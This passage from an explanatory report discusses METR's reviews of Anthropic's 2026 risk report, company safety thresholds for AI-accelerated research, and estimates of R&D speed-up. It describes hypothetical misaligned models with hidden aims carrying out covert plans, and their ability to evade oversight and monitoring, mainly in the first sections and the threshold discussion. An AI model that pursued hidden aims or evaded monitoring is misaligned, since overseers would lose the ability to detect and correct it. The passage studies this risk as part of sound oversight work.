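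METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but they weighed these arguments very differently. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

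METR based its review on Anthropic's internal report alone, without the wider access it received for later work. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none.

If the reviewers are right, the measurements of capability and the search for independent aims are closely connected. A longer time horizon would weaken the main reason for thinking that a bad aim couldn't do much harm, though it wouldn't show that Claude's aims had changed. Suppose a covert plan would take a skilled person 400 hours. With a 40-hour horizon and b equal to 1, as in the earlier example, a model would have about a 9% chance of completing a test task of that length. With the 403-hour horizon from the extrapolation, its chance would be about 50%. Both figures are probably too high for a real plan, which would be messier than a test task and would face people trying to stop it, but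 a longer horizon would clearly still raise the chance of success.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

Leading AI companies publish policies that set capability levels at which they must take more precautions. The most relevant levels concern AI that speeds up AI research, since this could make every other signal change faster. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below come from their 2025 policies. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

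| Policy | Threshold for AI research | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, updated in 2026 | A dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress | A speed-up that the company either observes or expects |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025, "High" | The equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model's effect on researchers' work, compared with 2024 |
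| The same framework, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Substantially faster AI progress, with a separate level for automating any Google team that improves AI | Observed progress for the first level, and ability at comparable cost for the second |

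Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to meet early because it requires only an expectation. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires about a fivefold speed-up if OpenAI judges by pace. All of these thresholds concern abilities or their effects on research, so a model with no aims of its own could cross them all. Google DeepMind's framework also covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. This is closer to the worry about hidden aims, but it still concerns what the model could do.

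The clearest estimate so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

That estimate is close enough to a doubling for people to disagree about the threshold. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase, for example, simple addition would credit it with a speed-up of 1.6 times, and other causes would explain the rest. The result also depends on the starting period, since researchers were already using AI to write code by 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as Mowshowitz (2026), in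 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

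On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic and Cotra agree that the company has reached the threshold but disagree about whether the acceleration has already happened.

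Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement. Anthropic gave METR internal figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants companies to compete over how much they disclose. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress should see the full version.
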